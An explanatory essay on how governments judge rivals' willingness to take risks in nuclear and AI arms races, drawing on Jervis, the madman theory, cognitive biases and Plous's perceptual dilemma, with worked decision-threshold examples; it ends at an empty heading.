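# Perceptions of adversary rationality in threat assessments of nuclear and AI arms races

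## What does it mean to call a rival state reckless or irrational?

A threat assessment is a judgement, usually by a government, of what a rival can do, wants to do and is likely to do. What a rival is likely to do depends heavily on how it handles risk, so governments that compete over dangerous technology have to guess how much danger the other side will accept. During the Cold War, these guesses were mostly about the Soviet Union. Team B, a panel of outside experts that reviewed US intelligence in 1976, concluded that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. People now make similar guesses about artificial intelligence when they claim that China will (or will not) be as cautious as the United States.

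An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up weapons, partly in response to each other. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them, so no one has yet been able to observe how those states behave with such weapons. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

Competitors in either field can face a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) cites Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, as arguing that a country unsure of Soviet intentions should build up its arms, because it will need them if the Soviets are aggressive and will only have wasted money if they are not. This argument leaves out the security dilemma, since it holds only if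 peaceful Soviet leaders would not see the build-up as a threat.

### Risk tolerance, perceived risk and stakes

People mean many things when they call a foreign leader irrational. *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen* (Campbell-Seremetis, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, begins with Neville Chamberlain lamenting in September 1938 that the fate of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". The dissertation lists several meanings, including that the leader will bear any cost, wants things he "objectively" should not want, always picks the aggressive option, or acts as if at random. Even Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of nuclear strategy, used more than one meaning. In one of his anecdotes, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seemed irrational because he decided by emotion, and in another because he behaved erratically.

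For judging how a rival will act under danger, three quantities matter, and the word "reckless" blurs them:

- Risk tolerance is how much chance of a bad outcome an actor accepts for a given gain, once its view of the odds and the stakes is held fixed.
- Perceived risk is how likely and how bad the actor believes the bad outcome to be.
- The stakes are what the actor stands to gain or lose under each option, including the option of doing nothing.

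Campbell-Seremetis similarly distinguishes judgement, which covers reading the situation and estimating the odds, from the value a leader puts on the possible results. Two leaders with the same appetite for risk will act differently if one thinks an accident unlikely or has more to lose by holding back. Hostility is separate from both, since a rival can wish an observer harm and be very careful in pursuing it.

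The distinction matters in practice because better information about a danger can change a rival's perception of the risk, and an observer can often change the stakes by changing its own conduct, but neither does much to change a real taste for gambling. Yet Jervis writes that when a rival does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives, not the situation it faced. He thought it worth exploring whether they more often misread the situation.

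### Why a rational state may take bad odds

Instrumental rationality means choosing means that fit one's own goals and beliefs, so even leaders whose goals horrify their neighbours can be rational. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, distinguishes between leaders whose opponents believe they calculate rationally but have extreme preferences, and leaders whose opponents believe they don't weigh consequences at all. Leaders with extreme preferences could mind the losses of war unusually little, value the disputed issue unusually highly, or tolerate an unusual amount of risk. Game theorists would call none of these preferences irrational. The first two concern the stakes of a conflict rather than tolerance for risk.

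Jervis argues that it can be rational for a state to fight a war it will probably lose, if victory would bring a great deal and defeat would be little worse than the concessions needed to avoid war. He states this condition in words, but it can also be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of victory, C the loss from defeat, K the loss from conceding and p the chance of winning. Fighting is better than conceding on average when pV − (1 − p)C > −K, which rearranges to p > (C − K)/(V + C). Suppose V = 50 and C = 100. If K = 0, fighting is better only when the chance of winning is above about 67%. If K = 90, the threshold falls to about 6.7%.

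Jervis explains several wars in roughly this way. Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they thought events were moving against them. Japan's leaders in 1941 overestimated their chances, expecting the United States to accept defeat in a limited war. But Jervis holds that they did not need that expectation to attack, because they saw giving up control of China as close to giving up national survival. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the odds at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships.

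A state facing losses may gamble because of the stakes, since waiting would leave it worse off, or because people facing losses become more tolerant of risk. Prospect theory, the account of choice under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts the second. In their model, each additional loss hurts less than the one before, so a certain loss can feel nearly as bad as a much larger uncertain one, which makes the gamble attractive.

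*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, tested how people weigh military deaths in a survey experiment with 2,957 US adults. Participants chose between continuing a ground war against Iran and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A strike that would cut American military deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 won less support than one that would cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. The participants were paid online respondents who read a mock news article, so the result is weak evidence of how a president with advisers would choose. Still, they were Americans, and departures from textbook rationality of this sort look like a general human trait. They give a state no reason to judge a rival's leaders less rational than its own.

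### A worked example

Suppose a state has a risky new system, military or AI, and may deploy it early. If deployment goes well the state gains G = 10. If there is an accident it loses L = 100. If it waits, it loses D because a rival gets ahead. With accident probability q, deploying brings (1 − q)G − qL on average and waiting brings −D. A risk-neutral state, meaning one that goes by the average outcome alone, therefore deploys when

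q < (G + D)/(G + L).

With D = 0 the threshold is 10/110, or 9.1%. With D = 15 it is 25/110, or 22.7%.

Suppose an observer assumes a 20% chance of an accident and no loss from waiting. Deployment then loses 12 on average, so the observer will call the state reckless if it deploys. At least three different states would have made the same choice to deploy.

| State | Accident probability it believes in | Cost of waiting it believes in | Average result of deploying | Result of waiting |
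|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in its system | 5% | 0 | +4.5 | 0 |
| Afraid of falling behind | 20% | 15 | −12 | −15 |
| Risk-tolerant | 20% | 0 | −12 | 0 |

Only the state in the bottom row fits the charge. It agrees with the observer about the odds and the stakes but takes a losing bet anyway. In utility terms, it must treat the loss of 100 as less than four times as bad as the gain of 10 is good. The fearful state may not be mistaken about anything. The confident state may be badly wrong about its own technology, which could make it just as dangerous, but its error is about the odds.

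The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted in L. If 70 of the 100 units of damage would fall on other countries and the state ignores that damage, its own L is 30, and the threshold with D = 0 rises to 25%. Its neighbours have good reason to object, but their objection is to its callousness, and the state might still be quite timid about risks to itself.

An observer's estimate of what a state loses by waiting needs particular scrutiny, because the observer is often the rival that would get ahead if that state waited. Each extra unit of this loss, D, raises the threshold by about 0.9 percentage points. If a government speeds up its own programme and then judges the other side as if it would lose nothing by waiting, it will mistake an effect of its own conduct for a trait of the other side.

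So behaviour alone cannot reveal risk tolerance. A formal result from machine learning extends this limit to goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer who does not know how rational an agent is cannot uniquely separate its behaviour into goals and a method of pursuing them. An agent that competently pursues a goal can act identically to one that reliably bungles the pursuit of the opposite goal. Watching the agent in more settings does not remove the ambiguity, and neither does a preference for simple explanations. The observer has to bring in assumptions from outside the observed behaviour. In the deployment example, these would come from independent evidence of what the state believed about q and D.

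### Feigned irrationality

Leaders can exploit this ambiguity by trying to look irrational. Daniel Ellsberg, a US nuclear strategist, argued in a 1959 lecture that a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe from someone who weighs the consequences, so a blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad". McManus recounts that Ellsberg saw two ways to do this. The blackmailer can seem unpredictable, so that opponents give any action he might take at least a 1% chance, or he can seem to have unusual preferences, such as indifference to the consequences of war. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant this as a warning about how adversaries might behave, not as advice to Washington. Richard Nixon named the idea the madman theory when he told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war.

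The tactic has a poor record. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, trace its failures to problems of signalling, credibility and assurance. Nixon's attempt illustrates the signalling problem. In 1969 he put some US nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten Moscow into pushing Hanoi to negotiate, but he kept the alert secret to avoid alarming the American public and US allies. Soviet officials noticed the changes but did not know what they were for. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) add in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* that some evidence suggests Soviet officials connected the alert with their border war with China. The alert also led to a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber.

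Khrushchev struggled to make his threats credible. He threatened war over Berlin from 1958 and cultivated a frightening manner, and the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him a madman capable of anything. But Nixon, then vice-president, returned from Moscow convinced that the table-pounding was for show, and Seitz and Talmadge conclude that Western leaders eventually dismissed the threats. A leader who seems mad about everything also struggles to give assurances, because he cannot credibly promise to stop once he has what he wants. His opponents therefore gain nothing by giving in.

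Statistical work mostly agrees. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) coded leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and found that such a reputation harms general deterrence and sometimes crisis bargaining, though it may help in crises under certain conditions. Campbell-Seremetis objects that a measure built on news reports cannot separate media rhetoric from what decision-makers believed, which seems fair. The best evidence that perceived madness can help comes from Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*. His five survey experiments found that it gives a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significantly hurts the leader at home. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because a leader must first convince opponents that the madness is real, and historical attempts often failed to do so.

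McManus expects a reputation for madness to help a leader most when opponents think his preferences are extreme on only one issue. Opponents still consider such a leader rational. Her example is Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, whom opponents at first thought fanatical about uniting Germans but otherwise open to a bargain.

A rival's wild threats are weak evidence of risk tolerance because they may be an act. Reactions to actual costs are better evidence. Seitz and Talmadge note that Donald Trump backed off his more extreme tariffs after the market fall of April 2025, and they say he is gaining a reputation as a reckless but cost-sensitive president. Commentators still disagree about how much of his conduct is tactical. A Washington Examiner opinion piece on his Iran strategy, *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), suggests that he may be doing openly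 and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret.

### Overrating and underrating

An observer overrates a rival's risk tolerance when it expects the rival to accept odds that the rival would refuse, and underrates it in the opposite case. Jervis, who writes mainly about misjudged hostility and resolve, describes how errors in either direction can end in war. Two states that exaggerate each other's hostility may arm and threaten each other until they fight over differences they could have settled. A state that underestimates an aggressor may offer compromises that the aggressor takes for weakness.

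When an observer underrates a rival's appetite for risk, the error tends to come to light because the rival does something the estimate had ruled out. But the surprise alone does not show that the observer made this error, because the rival's leaders may have thought the operation was safe. In that case, the observer misread their beliefs and may have been right about their appetite for risk. Showing that the observer underrated it requires a dated estimate that the rival would hold back, and documents written by the rival's side before the decision that show its leaders knew the odds were bad and did not think the alternative was worse.

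When an observer overrates a rival's recklessness, no such event exposes the error. The rival doesn't do the dangerous thing, and the observer can credit its own deterrent. To detect the error, a historian needs to find cases in which the rival had the opportunity, saw the odds and the stakes much as the estimate assumed, and still declined. Such cases are easy to overlook because scholars, as Jervis notes, are drawn more to conflicts than to peaceful dealings.

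A single case rarely shows whether an assessment of a rival was sound. If an analyst gives a 90% chance that a rival will attack and it does not, the estimate may still have been right, and only a long run of similar forecasts could show whether it was. A correct forecast does not prove good reasoning either. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, judged Hitler accurately soon after Hitler took power, but Jervis doubts that Vansittart reasoned better or had more evidence than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

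Even open archives may not settle what a state intended, since leaders' papers mix what they believed with what they wanted others to think they believed. The most useful documents are those the rival never expected the observer to see. Jervis cites the historian Robert Seton-Watson, who thought that Benjamin Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, and that even the most confirmed Russophobe in the cabinet would have been reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But Jervis adds that if the British had been able to read the telegrams, the tsar could have used them to deceive the cabinet, which would then have had no reason to trust them.

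## Why would an observer misjudge a rival's willingness to take risks?

Governments rarely see a rival's private communications, so they make assumptions about its willingness to take risks. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why these assumptions might err in a consistent direction. Most of their evidence concerns how hostile or threatening a rival looks, which is only indirect evidence about risk tolerance because a hostile rival can still be cautious.

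### Predicting other people's gambles

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on American students. In *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, Hsee and Weber (1997) compared what 399 students chose with what they predicted other people would choose. In one version, students chose between a sure sum of $400 to $1,600 and a coin flip that paid $2,000 or nothing. A risk-neutral person would take the flip whenever the sure sum was below $1,000. The students were much more cautious than that, but they expected other students to be bolder. The gap also appeared when the choices involved losses, and it persisted when Hsee and Weber offered $50 for a perfect set of predictions.

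In the $50 experiment, some students predicted the choices of an average student on their own campus. On average, these predictions were riskier than the choices students made for themselves, so the students had overestimated their peers' willingness to take risks.

Hsee and Weber's explanation is that people dread risk but struggle to imagine strangers feeling the same dread. They therefore predict something between their own preference and risk neutrality:

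predicted preference = w × own preference + (1 − w) × neutral,

where w is smaller when the other person is more abstract. In the first experiment, the scale ran from 1 (always takes the sure sum) to 8 (always gambles), with 4.5 as neutral. If w = 0.5, a cautious person at 3 predicts 3.75 and overrates others like herself. A bold person at 6 predicts 5.25 and underrates others like himself. So this explanation predicts overrating by cautious observers only, and the students were cautious.

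The gap vanished when students predicted the choices of the person sitting next to them, which suggests that it might shrink between leaders who know each other. But the sums of money were hypothetical, and the students were predicting the choices of people like themselves, so the results don't show how a cabinet judges an enemy.

Hsee and Weber also describe an earlier study of theirs in which both American and Chinese participants predicted that Americans would be more risk seeking, but the Chinese participants were significantly more so. Hsee and Weber suspect that both groups based their predictions on the adventurous Americans in films and television. The study shows that a stereotype shared by both groups can be wrong, but it measured personal choices, so it does not show that Chinese leaders are bolder than American ones.

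### Mirror imaging

Mirror imaging means assuming that a rival reasons and values things as the analyst does. During the Cold War, critics of détente often said that American policy rested on this mistake. In *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Baroch (1982) called détente an illusion and dismissed as a myth the 1960s hope that the Soviet and Western systems would converge. The report is advocacy and contains no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, since a government that fears war may assume that its rival fears war just as much.

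Mirror imaging pulls an observer's estimate of a rival's risk tolerance towards the observer's own. A cautious government will therefore underrate a bolder rival's willingness to take risks, and a reckless government will overrate that of a more cautious rival. People who blame mirror imaging for complacency assume that their own side is the more cautious one.

People may also project their own minds onto enemies less than they do onto friends. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph that reviews the psychology of how Americans and Chinese see each other, describes an experiment in which German participants assumed that people with German names shared more of their knowledge than people with Turkish names did. With outsiders, observers tend to fall back on stereotypes. In another study that Abbe reviews, US and British students overestimated how collectivist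 Chinese students were. (Abbe also uses "mirror image" in an older sense, from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, for two rivals who hold matching hostile pictures of each other. That is nearly the opposite of assuming that the rival thinks as the observer does.)

Governments seem to assume that their rivals see them as they see themselves. Jervis recounts that Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention in 1950 as US troops approached the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea. Acheson thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them, but China intervened.

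### Correspondence bias

American leaders assumed, Jervis writes, that only unremitting hostility could explain China's intervention in Korea in 1950. This is correspondence bias, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than by their situation. India made a similar mistake. It had understood China's point of view in 1950, but it saw the Chinese attack on its territory in 1962 as unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible.

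Acheson's case complicates the usual claim that this bias makes rivals look too dangerous. American leaders first underrated China's willingness to fight because they ignored how the advance looked from Beijing. Once China had fought, the same neglect led them to attribute the decision to its character. So an observer who neglects a rival's situation should underrate its willingness to take risks before it acts and overrate it afterwards, at least if the observer treats the act as a sign of a general taste for risk.

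Jervis thinks that states overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it. He argues that statesmen exaggerate how reasonable their own positions are and pay more attention to dramatic events, such as crises and occupations, than to cooperative acts. American statesmen, for example, inferred little from Soviet willingness to sign the 1955 treaty that restored Austria's independence. Jervis relies on examples, and a count of cases might not show that overestimation is more common. He also gives two exceptions, in which observers attributed too much of a rival's behaviour to fear. In the 1930s, the British thought that German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war, the Israelis thought that Egypt feared an attack.

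Laboratory studies have documented the bias well among Americans. Abbe reports that US respondents assume a speaker believes a position even when the speaker is paid to argue for it. East Asian participants tend to consider a wider range of explanations. In one experiment, participants judged whether a person who had been helpful before would help again, even if it meant missing another commitment. Korean participants considered both the person's past behaviour and the new situation, while Americans tended to disregard the situation. Similarly, American newspaper reports of murders focused on the killer's personality and attitudes, while Chinese reports focused more on circumstances.

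If this difference carried over to international politics, Chinese officials would judge the United States more accurately than American officials judge China. Abbe thinks Chinese observers may have a slight advantage, but her own review gives reasons to doubt it. One study compared US and Chinese participants on 12 cognitive tasks and found very few differences. Another found that people who want a quick, firm answer, as tired or hurried people do, rely more on their culture's usual explanation for behavior, which was the individual's character for Americans and the group's character for Chinese participants. A rival state is a group, so a Chinese official under pressure might well attribute US actions to the American character. In a 2016 survey of both publics, Chinese respondents also judged US intentions much more harshly than Americans judged China's.

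### Bad faith and hawkish biases

Some observers go further and decide that an enemy acts in bad faith whatever it does. They take its threats as its true character and its concessions as weakness or a trick. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) presents a case study of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who became the standard example of such an observer. According to Jervis, Dulles read a threatening motive into Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s, which a disinterested observer would have found at least partly cooperative.

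In *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, a thesis on how Washington saw the changes after Stalin's death in 1953, Ullrich finds that Dulles and Eisenhower did not change their view of the Soviet Union until 1956. Part of this delay may have been reasonable, since a government acting in bad faith would make friendly gestures too.

The belief that a rival acts in bad faith has a less clear effect on estimates of its risk tolerance. An observer may assume that such a hostile rival will run great risks to do harm. But an observer who thinks the rival makes concessions only out of weakness may expect it to back down whenever anyone pushes hard, and so underrate the danger it will accept.

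In a 2007 essay, *Why Hawks Win*, Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argued that common biases mostly favour hawks, the advisers who prefer confrontation. These biases include the attribution error, overconfidence, a tendency to devalue an offer because an adversary made it, and a readiness to gamble to avoid a sure loss. Later experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues suggest that hawkish biases persist when people decide in groups.

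But a bias can favour hawks without making the rival look reckless. Overconfident leaders may underrate the other side's resolve and go to war because they expect it to give way. Jervis notes that Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight. A readiness to gamble to avoid losses changes how much risk the observer accepts, not how much it expects the rival to accept. Only the attribution error and the devaluing of offers directly affect how the observer sees the rival, so Kahneman and Renshon's argument gives a stronger reason to expect conflict than to expect observers to overrate a rival's willingness to take risks.

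### The sense of power

Powerful countries have often seen grave threats in weak ones, even though ordinary strategic reasoning implies that stronger states should feel safer. Research on power may help explain why. People who feel powerful pay less attention to others, who have little control over what happens to the powerful. They rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, which tend to be distrustful in international politics.

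In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually attacking with it. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and that a strike on the nuclear programme had a 90% chance of destroying it. The rest read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10% chance of success. Participants leading the more powerful country rated the neighbour as more threatening, but only by about 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. In an extended version with 1,434 US adults in May 2024, those leading the stronger country were more likely than those leading a weaker one to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions. They were also more confident in their assessments and much keener on a preventive strike.

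The strike result is weak evidence of bias, because the stronger side had a 90% chance of success and the weaker side only 5%. An unbiased person would also favour striking more at 90%. This problem also weakens the evidence that intuition explains the effect. One of the three measures of intuitive thinking was agreement that it would be better to take risky military action now than to face possible losses later, which is a sensible view when the odds are good. The finding about aggressive intentions is stronger evidence of bias, because the neighbour's chance of attacking was the same in every condition.

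In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This correlation held after controlling for membership of the ruling party, but it does not show that feeling strong made them fearful.

The Cold War evidence comes from 300 volumes of US foreign policy documents from 1945 to 1988, which contain over 142 million words. A statistical model placed each word in a 300-dimensional space according to which other words appeared within six words of it, so words used in similar contexts lie close together. Terms for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility lay closer to terms for American strength than to terms for American weakness. The link weakened when the analysis controlled for words that suggest intuition, such as "feel" and "instinct". This fits the theory, but officials who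 write about a threat naturally go on to discuss what the United States can do about it, so the words would appear together even if feeling strong had no effect on anyone's judgement.

Together, these results make it fairly plausible that strength inflates fear of a rival's intentions, but they don't directly test whether it also makes the rival seem more willing to take risks.

### Hedging toward the worst case

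Intelligence agencies can overrate a rival even if no analyst has a distorted view of it. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of the CIA's retrospective *Watching the Bear*, writes that analysts sometimes hedged by leaning toward the most plausible worst case. They thought this prudent because underestimating the gravest threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only lead to more protection than necessary.

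In August 1950, an internal CIA memorandum argued that Soviet preparations strongly suggested that Moscow felt justified in running "a substantial risk of war" during the rest of that year. It credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, although Garthoff says that the country had no stockpile of ready weapons at the time. US intelligence agencies did not jointly judge until January 1952, and then with qualifications, that Moscow was unlikely to start a global war deliberately that year. The absence of such a war does not prove the earlier warnings wrong, for the reasons given in the previous section. But Garthoff also describes pressure towards the more alarming view. In April 1950, the CIA judged that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau all dissented, and the CIA abandoned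 the judgement two months later.

Hedging also affected estimates of weapons. In December 1957, analysts projected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four. Garthoff blames a lack of information and assumptions that leaned toward the worst case. Hedging cannot explain all the errors, though, because analysts underestimated some Soviet forces in the same decade, including medium bombers and, early on, the size of the army.

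The insurance argument deserves a serious answer. Let p be the chance that a rival will take a dangerous gamble, U the cost of being unprepared if it does, and O the cost of preparing for nothing. Preparing is better on average when pU > (1 − p)O, which rearranges to

p > O/(U + O).

If being unprepared for a real threat would do 19 times as much harm as preparing for one that doesn't exist, a government should prepare whenever the probability that the threat is real is above 5%. Abbe reports a similar argument that suspicion of outsiders may have been useful in evolution, because mistaking a hostile group for a friendly one can do far more harm than the reverse mistake.

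This is a good reason to prepare, but not a reason to change the estimate of p. An analyst who thinks there is a 5% chance of an attack should write 5% and let ministers decide what to do about it. If the analyst quietly raises the figure to be safe, ministers who add their own margin will count the same danger twice. If three people in turn each add 50% to a projection of 100 missiles, it becomes about 340.

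The calculation also treats O and p as fixed. Garthoff says that US analysts almost never recognised that Soviet plans might be partly a reaction to American policy, including policy based on their own estimates. When a rival does react, the insurance argument, like Perle's case for arming when in doubt, leaves out much of the harm. If unnecessary preparations set off an arms race that raises O from 1 to 9 while U stays at 19, the threshold rises from 5% to about 32%. If the preparations also frighten the rival into gambling, they raise p as well. Worst-case planning makes most sense for measures that the rival barely notices or has no reason to fear, such as shelters for one's own aircraft.

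### If states are usually rational

In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states are usually rational. They call a state rational when it bases its policy on a credible theory of how the world works and settles that policy through deliberation. If they are right, an observer should be slow to call a rival irrational, and psychological evidence from students and survey respondents may be a poor guide to how governments behave.

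But a state can meet this standard and still misjudge a rival, since a careful process can start from poor information or a credible but wrong theory. The American agencies, for example, deliberated at length over Soviet missiles. Rational states may also accept bad odds, and Jervis adds that one could even fight a war it was certain to lose, perhaps to show third countries that it will fight from a weak position. An observer who assumes that a rational rival will be careful may therefore badly underestimate the risks it will take.

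Each proposed cause should leave different traces in an observer's estimates.

| Cause | Predicted error | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions drift toward risk neutrality | A cautious observer overrates; a bold one underrates | The gap between the observer's own choices and its predictions shrinks after personal contact |
| Mirror imaging | A cautious observer underrates a bolder rival; a bold one overrates a more cautious rival | Analysts who would take more risk themselves expect more risk-taking from the rival |
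| Correspondence bias | Underrating before a rival reacts to pressure, overrating afterwards | The observer cites circumstances when its own side does the same thing |
| Belief in bad faith | Usually overrating, but underrating if concessions look like weakness | Even a costly concession leaves the estimate unchanged |
| Hawkish biases | Mixed: the rival looks hostile but also easy to beat | Officials call the rival aggressive and still expect it to back down |
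| Sense of power | Overrating by the stronger side | Estimates rise with the observer's own strength while the rival's conduct stays the same |
| Worst-case hedging | Overrating | The official estimate is higher than the analysts' private best guess |

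## Do people misjudge rivals when the answer can be checked?

Each of these causes should produce an error, but a rival government's real preferences are usually hidden, so the size of the error is hard to measure. Surveys partly solve this problem. Researchers can ask people in one country what they want or would choose, ask people in another country to predict those answers, and compare the two. The psychologist Scott Plous used this method to study preferences about nuclear arms, and Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber used it to study preferences about gambles in the United States and China.

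### The perceptual dilemma

Game theorists usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both disarmed. In this model, each superpower correctly believes that the other would most like to be the only one arming, so an arms race can occur without either side being mistaken.

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, questioned whether the superpowers had these preferences. He surveyed US senators on how they valued the possible combinations of arming and disarming, used stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public declarations from both countries. He concluded that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that neither side's view matched the true preferences.

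Plous called this situation a perceptual dilemma. In his later definition, both sides prefer mutual reductions to every other outcome and consider disarming while the other side arms the worst outcome. But each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for the state making the choice. Plous's conditions don't determine some of the middle rankings, so the table uses the usual game-theory order for those.

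| Outcome | Ranking each side attributes to the other (prisoner's dilemma) | Ranking each side really has (assurance game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both reduce | 3 | 4 |
| It arms, the other reduces | 4 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It reduces, the other arms | 1 | 1 |

A rival with the prisoner's dilemma ranking will arm whatever the other side does, so a state that believes it faces such a rival will arm too. Both sides therefore arm, as they would in a real prisoner's dilemma, and someone who can only count weapons cannot tell the two situations apart. Each side can also take the other's new weapons as proof that its suspicion was right.

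A state doesn't need to be sure of the worst before it arms. Suppose it values mutual reduction at 10, arming alone at 8 and mutual arming at 0, and it loses L if it disarms alone. If r is the chance that the rival will reduce, then reducing is better on average when 10r − (1 − r)L > 8r, which rearranges to

r > L/(L + 2).

With L = 2, the state should reduce if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to show restraint. With L = 18, it needs to be more than 90% sure. A state that puts the chance at 80% will then arm, even if its estimate is reasonable. So two states that both want restraint can end up in an arms race without either having badly misjudged the other, if being caught disarmed is bad enough. To show a perceptual dilemma, a researcher has to measure the states' beliefs about each other and find that they are wrong.

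Some wrong beliefs about a rival's preferences also don't affect predictions of what it will do. Suppose the rival prefers mutual arming to mutual reduction, perhaps because its arms industry keeps the regime in power. An observer who thinks the rival is in a prisoner's dilemma wrongly believes it prefers mutual reduction, but still correctly expects it to arm.

### Can the stated preferences be trusted?

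Politicians have a reason to sound peaceful when asked about nuclear weapons, so their survey answers could look the same in three different situations. If both sides are answering honestly, Plous's interpretation holds. If both are hiding a wish for advantage, the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. If only one side is hiding such a wish, the other side's suspicion is accurate and its weapons may be a sensible precaution.

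The evidence on Soviet preferences is the weakest. Surrogates could report only what they thought Soviet leaders wanted, and both governments' public declarations were partly propaganda. The evidence on what American politicians believed is better, because Plous asked senators, who had some power over the arms race. They vote on defence budgets, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of those present.

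Outsiders have less reason to flatter either superpower. When Australian researchers put Plous's question to federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, army groups and peace groups, respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma. The groups differed, but respondents often considered both superpowers aggressive, even though Australia was an American ally.

This result counts somewhat against Plous, since it suggests that disinterested people did not believe either side's claim to have peaceful preferences. But the Australians could not see either government's true preferences. They may have inferred from the large arsenals that both governments were aggressive by nature, which is the error that correspondence bias predicts. Asking outsiders removes the motive to flatter oneself, but not this bias.

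Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders. He presented their answers as part of his evidence that the perceptual dilemma was a better model than the prisoner's dilemma. He accepted that Soviet and American preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma throughout much of the Cold War, but argued that the perceptual dilemma fitted more recent years.

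If Plous is right, an American hawk who said in the 1960s that Moscow wanted a one-sided advantage may well have been correct, but would have been wrong to keep saying so after Soviet preferences had changed.

There are few other studies to settle the matter. Kause et al. (2026) systematically mapped research on what people know and believe about nuclear weapons, and describe a history of "occasional, scattered, one-off studies". They found renewed interest in the subject but not yet a coherent research community.

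### Does restraint reveal which game a rival is playing?

Reassurance should change the behaviour of a rival that arms only out of fear, but a rival that wants an advantage can exploit it. Plous (1987) tested this difference in a follow-up article, also titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*. He placed participants in either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma and compared two strategies for dealing with them. The first was to match whatever the participant did, and the second was to cooperate unconditionally for a period before switching to matching.

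Pure matching sustained competitive behaviour, attitudes and emotions in both games. This makes sense because a frightened player who arms first sees the opponent arm in reply and feels the fear was justified. Opening with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation from participants in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

A series of gestures might work where one fails. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival prefers mutual reduction, and that a rival with this preference is ten times as likely to make a particular unilateral cut as a rival seeking advantage. The odds start at 1 to 4. One cut raises them to 10 to 4, or about 71%, and a second independent cut raises them to 100 to 4, or about 96%. If the state needs 90% confidence before it reduces its own weapons, it needs to see both cuts. In 1993, Plous proposed a clear, time-limited series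 of disarmament initiatives. The time limit presumably matters because it caps the loss if the rival takes advantage.

The calculation depends heavily on the factor of ten. An observer convinced of a rival's bad faith assumes that a rival seeking advantage would be just as likely to make the same gesture. If that is true, the gesture carries no information.

The experiment shows how people behave once a researcher has placed them in a perceptual dilemma, but it cannot show that the superpowers were in one. Critics also doubt that real rivals respond to restraint in this way. In 2021, a panel at the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US think tank, argued that American inaction had not led adversaries to hold back and had sometimes encouraged them to arm further. Its most obvious example was that Russia had not matched American restraint on nuclear tests that produce an explosive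 yield. The panel also recalled that opponents of missile defence in the 1960s and 1970s had promised that American restraint would stop the Soviet Union from deploying more intercontinental missiles.

The Soviet Union did go on deploying them, which contradicts the theory that restraint reliably produces restraint. It is weaker evidence against Plous, who accepts that the prisoner's dilemma fitted much of this period. It is also unclear how much restraint Moscow saw. In 1972 the United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences, but in 1970 it had begun deploying Minuteman missiles that each carried several warheads. A Soviet planner who considered both could reasonably have concluded that there was no restraint to reciprocate.

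### Predicting American and Chinese gambles

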